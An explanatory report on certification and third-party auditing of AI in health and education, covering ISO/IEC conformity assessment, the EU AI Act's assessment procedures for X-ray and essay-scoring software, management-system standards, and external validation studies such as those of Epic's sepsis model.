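# Certification and Third-Party Auditing of AI in Health and Education

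## What certification of an AI system means

To certify an AI system, a body independent of its maker and buyer checks the system, or an organisation that builds or uses it, against published requirements and vouches for the result in writing. Such bodies have long certified electrical appliances, medical devices and food, but have only recently begun to certify AI.

Two hypothetical but typical systems serve as examples here. In a hospital, software analyses each chest X-ray as it comes off the machine and moves those that look urgent, such as ones that seem to show a collapsed lung, to the top of the radiologist's list. At a university, software scores applicants' essays, and admissions staff use the scores to decide which files to read closely. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the company that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name is the provider,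 and the hospital or university that uses it is the deployer.

The provider of the X-ray software knows where the training images came from, how many collapsed lungs the software missed in testing, and what the last update broke. The hospital gets a demonstration and some figures that the provider chose. It could run a trial, but collapsed lungs are uncommon, and a small hospital might wait many months for enough cases to tell a good product from a mediocre one. It is even harder for the university to judge its software, because nobody can settle the right score for an essay the way a later scan can settle a diagnosis, and the university never learns how the applicants it turned away would have done. Patients and applicants do not choose the software, often have little choice of institution, and may not know that software played a part in the decision.

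Buyers of many other goods are in a similar position. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe buyers as increasingly relying on formal methods to find out whether products consistently meet their needs. Certification is one of those methods, in which someone other than the seller examines what the buyer cannot.

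### Who does the checking

The vocabulary of certification comes from ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something meets stated requirements. The term applies no matter who does the assessment, and the result can be negative.

If the X-ray company tests its own software, that is a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, even if the company hires a consultant and controls the work. If the hospital tests the software before buying it, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not cover payment,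 so a certifier still counts as a third party when the company it assesses pays the bill.

Any of these parties can carry out an audit, in which the auditor gathers evidence and judges how far it satisfies requirements set beforehand. Many audits end with only a report. For a certificate, someone must also review the evidence, decide that the system meets the requirements, and issue a statement saying so. The statement is called a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. ISO and IEC have no term for a statement issued by a buyer. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier is competent to carry out a particular kind of assessment.

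People who work on AI use these words loosely. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion-recognition software behind an art installation, a film whose story changes with the viewer's facial expression. They assessed it for reliability and fairness, two of the six areas in a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Fixing the faults they found improved the software, and they judged that the new version passed. In ISO/IEC's terms, though, the result was a declaration because the people who built the system also assessed it, and "self-certification" is a contradiction. The team concluded that the exercise could not replace compliance with the AI Act.

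According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's declaration is usually enough when one or more of these conditions hold: failure does little harm, suppliers of bad products face suitable penalties, or someone can get those products off the market. The X-ray software is a poor candidate because missing a collapsed lung can kill. Errors in the essay software are hard to detect, and penalties won't deter its supplier if no applicant can tell that a score was wrong. EU law requires an outside assessor for much medical software. Providers of high-risk education systems, however, assess themselves, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*.

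### From the law to the certificate

If the X-ray software goes to a certifier, the certifier's verdict depends on earlier work by other people and on those who supervise the certifier.

Certification starts with a requirement. The AI Act places its main demands on the systems it classes as high-risk, which must, for example, be suitably accurate and allow people to oversee them. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). These requirements are too general for an assessor to check. To check the accuracy of a system that reads X-rays, an assessor needs to know how accurate it must be, on whose X-rays, and by what measure.

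Technical committees answer such questions in a published standard, which gives the certifier specific things to check. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one for this purpose, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have met the matching part of the law. Much therefore depends on what the committees decide and what they leave out. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed for more openness about the committees' work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

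Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, which will not ensure that the pot is electrically safe. An X-ray standard written only with adult patients in mind would have the same sort of gap, and even the most careful certifier could not fill it.

The certifier applies the standard and issues a certificate to the provider, which shows it to hospitals. According to ISO/IEC, the certificate conveys assurance but is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The certifier, in turn, gives the accreditor evidence of its own competence and impartiality. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, describe the EU arrangement, in which a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors the private certifiers. Accreditation is a finding that the certifier can do a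 specific job, but an accredited certifier can still misjudge a particular X-ray product.

The state relies on that finding when it decides whether to appoint the certifier as a notified body, which may carry out the assessments EU law requires. Accreditation is the preferred proof of competence, though not the only possible one. Governments also helped set the original requirement, so they are involved at both the start and the end of the chain.

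According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditors vouch for themselves with a first-party statement that they comply with the international standard for accreditors. Staff from similar bodies may then check them through peer assessment. The top level of the system therefore still relies on an organization's claims about itself, which certification is meant to avoid.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate for AI in a hospital can cover the product, the provider's management system or the hospital's own practices. A buyer who confuses these can make a serious mistake.

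Suppose a certifier runs version 4 of the X-ray software on several thousand images from six hospitals and certifies that it detects a stated share of the collapsed lungs. This product certificate is useful, but the hospital can't learn from it whether the company will test version 5 as thoroughly, or what the company does when a radiologist reports a collapsed lung that the software missed.

For that, the hospital would want a certificate for the provider's management system, the arrangements an organisation uses to meet its objectives. The most relevant part is the quality management system, which consists of documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring products. Auditors read the procedures and check that staff follow them. But a company can follow a sound procedure and still produce mediocre software, because its training images were poor or because the procedure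 let it set its own pass mark. The auditor can confirm that the company measured the miss rate, recorded it and had a manager sign it off, but may never have had to ask whether that rate is tolerable in a busy emergency department.

Then there is the hospital. A fine product from a well-run company does nothing for a patient whose X-ray goes to the top of a list that nobody reads between midnight and six. The hospital may use portable machines whose images look unlike the ones in the test. Its radiologists may come to trust the software and skim whatever it leaves unflagged. Someone certifying the hospital's practices would look at staffing, training and local checks of the results, and could find all of them in order around software that is no good. (A hospital that checks its results is at least likelier to notice.)

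The essay software raises the same difficulty. A product certificate might establish that its scores agree with experienced readers' scores. But the certificate would not help an applicant whose university used the score as a cut-off and never opened the files that fell below it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, came out in December 2023. Autischer and colleagues point out that it is a management standard and not a technical specification for individual systems. The phrase "ISO-certified AI" is therefore easy to misread as meaning that a product has been tested.

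The standard is also very broad, covering any organisation, of any size or type, that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, according to CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The X-ray company, the hospital and the university could all hold the same certificate for quite different activities. Certification is already under way. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the British certifier BSI was the first that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredited to certify organisations against the standard.

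To help prevent this misreading, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), requires such certifiers to state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The X-ray company may tell hospitals that its management system is certified, but the certificate does not entitle it to put a certification mark on the software.

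The "organisation" certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can be a single department, as the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. A newly formed company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if it can show the right policies, procedures and governance. An X-ray start-up could therefore hold the certificate before any hospital had switched its software on. The client may also withhold confidential material, including source code and raw data, from the auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier asks about this in advance, and the audit can go ahead if the certifier judges that it can do the job without the material.

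The certificate still has some value. The management system has to address risk, data quality and the validation of algorithms, and the audit team must, as a group, be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the system responsible. A product certifier may also take the certificate into account in a separate product scheme to avoid repeating tests. A hospital can reasonably read the certificate as a sign that someone at the company is managing these matters, but it should first check the stated scope and then ask for the test results.

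An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act's final text, and that the Europeans wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for that reason. EN 18286 entered into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI explains that ISO/IEC 42001 covers good AI governance across an organisation, while EN 18286 covers the quality management that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

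EN 18286 makes only a limited difference to someone buying X-ray software. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how the provider works. A provider that follows it has dealt with one of the Act's requirements, but the accuracy of the software comes under another. Buyers also cannot tell from the prefix "EN" whether a standard was written to support the Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard and carries the prefix too. Of the two, CEN and CENELEC wrote only EN 18286 for that purpose.

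### Approvals, badges and research

A regulator's approval is permission, while a certificate is evidence that somebody may or may not require. In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration decides for itself whether X-ray software of this kind may go on sale, and a company that sells it without the agency's consent breaks the law. ISO/IEC list regulators among their examples of second parties, reasoning that regulators represent users' interests.

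In practice the two often overlap, because regulators rely on private certifiers. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission requires radio transmitters to be certified and approves private organisations to certify them. Much of the EU's product law works similarly. Where a notified body's certificate is a legal condition of sale, a private firm's decision has much the same effect on the provider as a regulator's would.

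The key question about a badge or label is who did the checking. Some badges rest on a pledge or a form that the company filled in about itself, which makes them declarations rather than certifications. A voluntary label can still be backed by certification. ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is entirely voluntary, and Carnahan and Phelps note that it depends on independent third-party certification. Hospitals and schools now encounter voluntary schemes for AI too, and they can't judge how thorough a scheme's checks are from the fact that it is voluntary.

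Independent research can be more revealing than any of these. A university team that runs the X-ray software on its own hospital's images can investigate questions that no standard covers and publish unfavorable results. But Carnahan and Phelps insist that testing produces information and does not include an attestation. The researchers have not undertaken to say whether the product meets a set of requirements, and they have no certificate to withdraw if it later stops meeting them. Many certification schemes also include surveillance, meaning checks that the certifier makes after issuing the certificate, whereas nobody is obliged to repeat a study, even if the provider releases a new version a week after it appears.

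## Which systems the law sends to an outside assessor

The AI Act classes both the X-ray software and the essay software as high-risk, but it requires an outside assessor only for the X-ray software. This is because Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class, and Article 43 assigns a different assessment to each.

### The X-ray software

Article 6(1) bases its risk classification on older product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law already requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

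The Medical Devices Regulation is one of those laws. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk, and a manufacturer generally needs a notified body for anything above class I. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class III, as Jacobs and colleagues note, if the resulting decisions may cause death or irreversible harm. The X-ray company and its assessor might disagree about the class, but any class from IIa up requires a notified body, which makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the same is true of the vast majority of medical devices that use AI, including diagnostic imaging software. The main exceptions are devices that their makers may assess themselves, such as some in class I.

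Since July 2026 the Act has provided that AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component. A provider would have only a weak argument that this exclusion covers X-ray software that saves time by reordering a radiologist's list. The exclusion does not apply where a failure would endanger health, and the software does not have to be a component of anything, because it is itself a medical device.

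To avoid two separate assessments, Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the procedure in device law. The notified body that examines the software as a medical device also checks it against the AI Act's requirements.

### The essay software

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk because of its use. The uses appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, among them biometrics, employment and law enforcement. Point 3 deals with education and vocational training and lists four uses:

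- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can get access to;
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour.

The essay software falls under admission. The list also includes software that marks exams, places pupils in ability groups or watches candidates through a webcam, but not software that drafts lesson plans. Tutoring software is on the list only if it evaluates what the student has learned.

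Article 6(3) then exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. Software that checks whether each applicant has attached an essay would qualify.

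Admissions staff use the essay company's scores to choose which files to read closely, so a low score can settle the outcome, even though the company might claim that its scores are only preparation for the staff's work. The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. Scoring named applicants very probably counts as profiling.

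The provider makes this judgment itself. It must document its reasons before the product goes on sale, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed two items from the database entry. One was the provider's summary of its grounds for claiming the exemption, so outsiders can now see that a company has claimed it but not why.

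If a system is still high-risk under the education heading, its provider assesses it itself, which the Act calls internal control. Article 43(2) prescribes this for everything in Annex III except biometrics. A biometrics provider can also choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

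### What each procedure involves

Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets them too. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark (which indicates that a product meets the relevant EU rules), and registers the system.

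Suppose the essay company discovers that its software marks down applicants who learned English late. Its own staff decide whether the fault is serious enough to delay the launch. If they decide it isn't, no outsider will have seen the test results, and there will be no refusal on record. An authority can demand the documentation later. That authority is a national one, unless the software is built on the company's own general-purpose AI model, in which case it is usually the EU's AI Office. A public university must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the software, but it relies heavily on what the provider tells it.

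Under Annex VII, a notified body, rather than the provider, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider applies to one body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), but only when every other reasonable means of checking has failed.

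If the software does not meet the requirements, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. The provider can appeal. The notified body must report the refusal to the authority that supervises it and to other notified bodies, so the provider cannot hide it when applying elsewhere. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

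Only biometric systems go through all of Annex VII. Since the July amendment, however, most of its provisions also apply to the chest X-ray software through the device procedure, including the quality management assessment, access to data and models, the retraining rule and continued surveillance. An outside assessor can therefore examine the X-ray product's training data, while the essay product is assessed by its provider's own compliance department.

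### Why education providers assess themselves

According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, and the risks in areas such as education are different. For example, a certifier that can test an infusion pump may not know how to tell whether an essay score is fair.

Article 43(6) shows that the legislators saw self-assessment as provisional. It allows the Commission to move education and the other self-assessed areas to Annex VII, in whole or in part, without a new Act. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

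Very few notified bodies were ready when the present device laws took effect, and the shortage delayed certification. By December 2025 there were 51 for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023). Legislators had to extend the deadlines for older devices more than once to keep products on the market. Schools could have faced the same problem if every maker of marking or admissions software had needed a certificate on the day the AI Act's duties began.

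Cost is the other practical objection, and the evidence again comes from devices. The Commission's own evaluation found that the device laws had made products safer, but that the costs to manufacturers were high and often disproportionate. It also found that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to get. Small companies complained most. An education company with a dozen employees could face similar costs, although even a fee that is a burden to the company may be small relative to the number of applicants its software scores.

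The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act. By October 2026 they had published one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, and were still developing the rest. An outside assessor would therefore have had no agreed test of whether an AI system scores essays accurately enough.

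This is the weakest of the three reasons, because the provider has no agreed test either. For biometrics, the Act responds to the same gap in the opposite way, requiring the provider to go to a notified body where standards are missing. The reasoning is that a company should not interpret a vague requirement when it profits from a generous reading. That applies equally to essay scoring. The shortage of competent assessors is a better defence of the present arrangement, though that defence should weaken as notified bodies gain experience with AI.

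### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

These dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed to tie the start to when standards and guidance were ready, but the legislators dropped that mechanism, as Taylor Wessing notes. If the remaining standards are late again, the essay company will have to assess its product against the Act's general wording.

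A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. It can therefore gain a good deal by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline may cover an essay product that a public university buys, depending on whether the university counts as a public authority. An essay product sold only to private universities has no final deadline.

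The same rule can postpone the AI requirements for an older X-ray product, but the product still needs a certificate from an outside assessor under device law. Older essay software may not undergo any formal assessment.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI. Someone who wanted outside assessment in education could also object that the amendment changed too little, since it left Article 43(2) as it was.

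### The dispute over medical devices

Device makers did not want the AI Act's requirements added to those of device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), their trade association, MedTech Europe, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so a second set of obligations adds paperwork and may delay useful products without making anyone safer. The association wanted any rules on AI to reach devices only through device law.

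Parliament sided with the industry and supported moving the device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products under Section B, so the EU has to write them into the product law instead. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of obligations, and the deal of 7 May 2026 adopted the Council's position. Machinery did move to Section B, after pressure from Germany.

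Device makers got a partial concession. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it will limit for which products. It may limit a requirement only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must also request standards that let a company comply with both laws together. This is a sensible way to test the industry's claim, because the Commission has to compare the two laws one requirement at a time. For example, device law has long required risk management, and an X-ray company should not have to do it twice, but device law may not have equally strict requirements on biased training data.

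The wider argument is now over COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the device laws, which would also move them to Section B. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. A vote in the full Parliament was due in December 2026, according to the Spanish health news site Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Devices remain in Section A unless Parliament and the Council both agree to the change, and the Council opposed the same move only months earlier.

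If the bill moved medical devices to Section B, a notified body would still check a hospital's X-ray software, because device law requires it, but the requirements it checks against would change. When the legislators moved machinery, they obliged the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For devices, much would depend on whether the final text contained a similar obligation and whether the Commission met it in time.

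Other parts of the bill do affect the outside check. The European Commission proposes to lower the risk class of some software and to reduce the notified body's work on devices in classes IIa and IIb. The notified body could examine the technical documentation of one representative device for a whole group of products, or even for a company's entire range. If the X-ray company sold ten products, the assessor might look closely at only one, which might not be the one that finds collapsed lungs.

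### Borrowed risk classes

Jacobs and colleagues object to the whole approach of Article 6(1). Most of the product laws in Annex I were written before anyone expected AI in the products, and their risk classes reflect the dangers of the product without it. Adding AI can make a product riskier. But if the product law does not require a third-party assessment, the AI does not count as high-risk under Article 6(1), however it behaves. They point out that, according to the Act's preamble, product laws do not cover risks specific to AI, yet the Act uses those laws to determine which AI is high-risk.

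The objection has less force in hospitals than elsewhere. The device rules classify software by what could happen if someone acts on its output. This is a fair measure of the danger in an X-ray tool, whether or not it uses AI, and the rules send most such software to a notified body. They account less well for how AI fails. A tool can do well on average but badly on one group of patients, or get worse as a hospital changes its machines. These faults affect what an assessor should look for more than whether an assessor is needed.

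A more specific gap concerns custom-made devices, nearly all of which device law exempts from third-party assessment, even in class III, unless they are implants. An AI system in an exempt device is therefore not classed as high-risk, so it needs no outside assessor and does not have to meet any of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues want legislators to close this gap urgently, but the July amendment did not. The gap is narrow at present because a custom-made device is one that a manufacturer makes to a written prescription for a particular patient, so a tool that reads every X-ray in a hospital would not qualify. It could widen if companies begin to build models for individual patients.

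The paper also criticises the assessment procedures. It argues that a single inspection can establish little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so an assessor must examine the organisation behind it and continue monitoring. Several product laws allow procedures that do neither. When the paper was written, the Commission had proposed to add an assessment of quality management but delete the provisions on examining the system's documentation and testing it, which could have led to audits that examined the company but not the product. The final Article 43(3) requires the quality management assessment, keeps the provisions the Commission wanted to delete, and adds surveillance, so it largely answers this criticism.

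They have not answered it for education. Under Annex VI the provider assesses its own quality management once, with no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. If one inspection by an outside expert is inadequate for an opaque system, one inspection by the company that built it is unlikely to be enough. The essay company must still monitor its product after sale, but nobody has to come back to check that it does.

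### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, FDA staff review most devices that need permission, although accredited outside reviewers handle some lower-risk ones. A company with a new X-ray triage product usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. No federal agency conducts a comparable review of the essay software. Universities must obey discrimination and student privacy laws, but those laws do not require anyone to test the software before an admissions office uses it.

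The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator relies on private approved bodies, which resemble notified bodies, to assess devices above the lowest risk class, and Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark. Suppliers of school software need no outside assessment before they sell it. In all three systems, a hospital's X-ray software generally gets an independent check before sale, while a university's essay software doesn't. Only the EU requires any formal assessment of the essay software.

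Rules designed for products on sale are a poor fit for models that hospitals build themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres both develop and use. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts RAPS consulted supported the plan.

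There is a good case for treating systems that hospitals build for themselves differently from those they buy. A hospital that built its own X-ray tool would know where the training images came from and could see how its patients fared, so it would already have much of the information that a buyer needs from certification. But it would also be judging its own work, with no supplier to complain to and perhaps some pride in the project.

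The EU exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from most of the device rules, if nothing on the market meets its patients' needs equally well. No notified body assesses them, so on a plain reading of Article 6(1) the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply either. COM(2025) 1023 would loosen the exemption by letting a hospital pass such a device to another hospital where public health or patient safety justifies it. The second hospital would not have built the device, so it would know about as much as any other buyer.

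## What outside testing finds that self-assessment misses

The AI Act requires the X-ray company to use an outside assessor but lets the essay company assess itself. How much this difference matters depends on whether outsiders who repeat providers' tests get the same results. The best-documented comparison involves software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill.

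### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software recalculates each patient's risk score from the data in the record and alerts staff if the score passes a set level. In its information sheet, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

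In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their own test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019, and identified sepsis using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the stays that involved sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, published by NHLBI, the federal heart and lung institute that supported the research. A patient flagged by the model had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

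Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Their results differed for that reason, not because Epic had miscalculated. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then.

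The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports on a later study at the same hospital that measured how much the timing matters. The study covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers counted every score during a patient's stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time, a figure a provider could have published truthfully. The rate fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

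These findings do not establish whether the alerts help patients. Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its early warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Even a mediocre alert might help by prompting a nurse to check the patient again.

### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, an Epic spokesperson said this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model. The definition dates from 2016, two years before the first model's release. Epic also switched to a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients.

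Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which supported Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. It kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis.

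The outside test still gave hospitals information they could not get from Epic's AUC. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching that share required an alert score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The model also has no reliable score for patients in their first hour if their blood count is not back. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases depending on the site. All four hospital systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results do not cover a hospital that installs it as supplied.

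As of August 2025, four years after the unfavourable Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version and 95 were using the new one.

### Patients unlike the provider's

Providers' and outsiders' results can differ because the patients differ, the provider publishes only some results, or nobody checked an important requirement. Reading the provider's file helps an outsider address some of these problems much more than others.

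Epic's old sepsis model shows how much a tool's accuracy can depend on the patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, according to figures that Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Published outside tests have put its AUC anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The top of that range matches the performance Epic advertised, and the bottom is slightly worse than chance.

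Software that reads medical images has the same problem. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of them (81%), and for 21, about a quarter, it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewers looked for study features associated with the size of the drop and found none, so a buyer could not have told from a study's design which algorithms would perform worse elsewhere.

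Later reviews suggest that the drop persists but is often modest. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, though from only six studies, none of them on X-rays. In one, neck-fracture software still caught about 85% of fractures in an older group of injured patients, but it correctly cleared only 70% of people without a fracture, down from 94%. The reviewers thought that study's patient selection was prone to bias. If the X-ray software failed in the same way, it would still find the collapsed lungs, but it would also put many healthy people at the top of the radiologist's list.

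Results for particular diseases are mixed. A 2026 review of software for a type of brain tumour, *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, found an AUC of 0.91 on familiar data and 0.88 on outside data, a gap that chance could explain. In oesophageal cancer, AUCs gradually fell on outside data between 2019 and 2026 but rose slightly on familiar data, according to *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer After Neoadjuvant Therapy*.

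Reading the provider's file cannot show how the software performs on other patients, because the file describes only the provider's own. Somebody has to test the software on patients from elsewhere. The provider could do this if it can get the data, but such tests are uncommon. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, recorded testing at outside or multiple sites in only 5.5% of the publications it analysed.

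### Results that buyers do not see

A company that runs ten tests and publishes the best three misleads its customers even if all three are accurate. Buyers can rarely tell whether this has happened. Epic keeps its model documentation behind a customer login, and it gave Wong and colleagues its figures for the second sepsis model in a Microsoft Teams meeting.

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and set the results beside Epic's own:

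| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool performs about as advertised and the end-of-life tool does not, but a hospital could not have predicted this from Epic's figures. The table does not prove that Epic chose its results selectively, however. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life tool included only cancer patients. The third covered older people in general and found 0.82, which halves the gap. The outside figures may also be too high, since researchers with disappointing results are less likely to publish them.

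The evidence on radiology products is similarly indirect. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published research on 173 products that carried the CE mark in March 2023 and found none for 34% of them. Of the 421 papers new since their 2020 review, only 45% were independent of the vendor. EU device law requires clinical evidence for every such product, but the public cannot see it, so some of the 34% may have excellent unpublished results.

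An outsider with access to the provider's file helps most by finding test results that the provider left out of its marketing. For example, a notified body can ask the maker of an X-ray AI tool for every test it ran and compare the results with the claims in the brochure. This works only if the company kept the bad results.

### Requirements nobody checked

Epic's original figures did not show whether its model could warn doctors before they suspected sepsis themselves, which is what mattered most to a ward. A clinician reading the file could have noticed that Epic dated sepsis from the doctors' own actions, but only a test revealed that the model was barely better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis.

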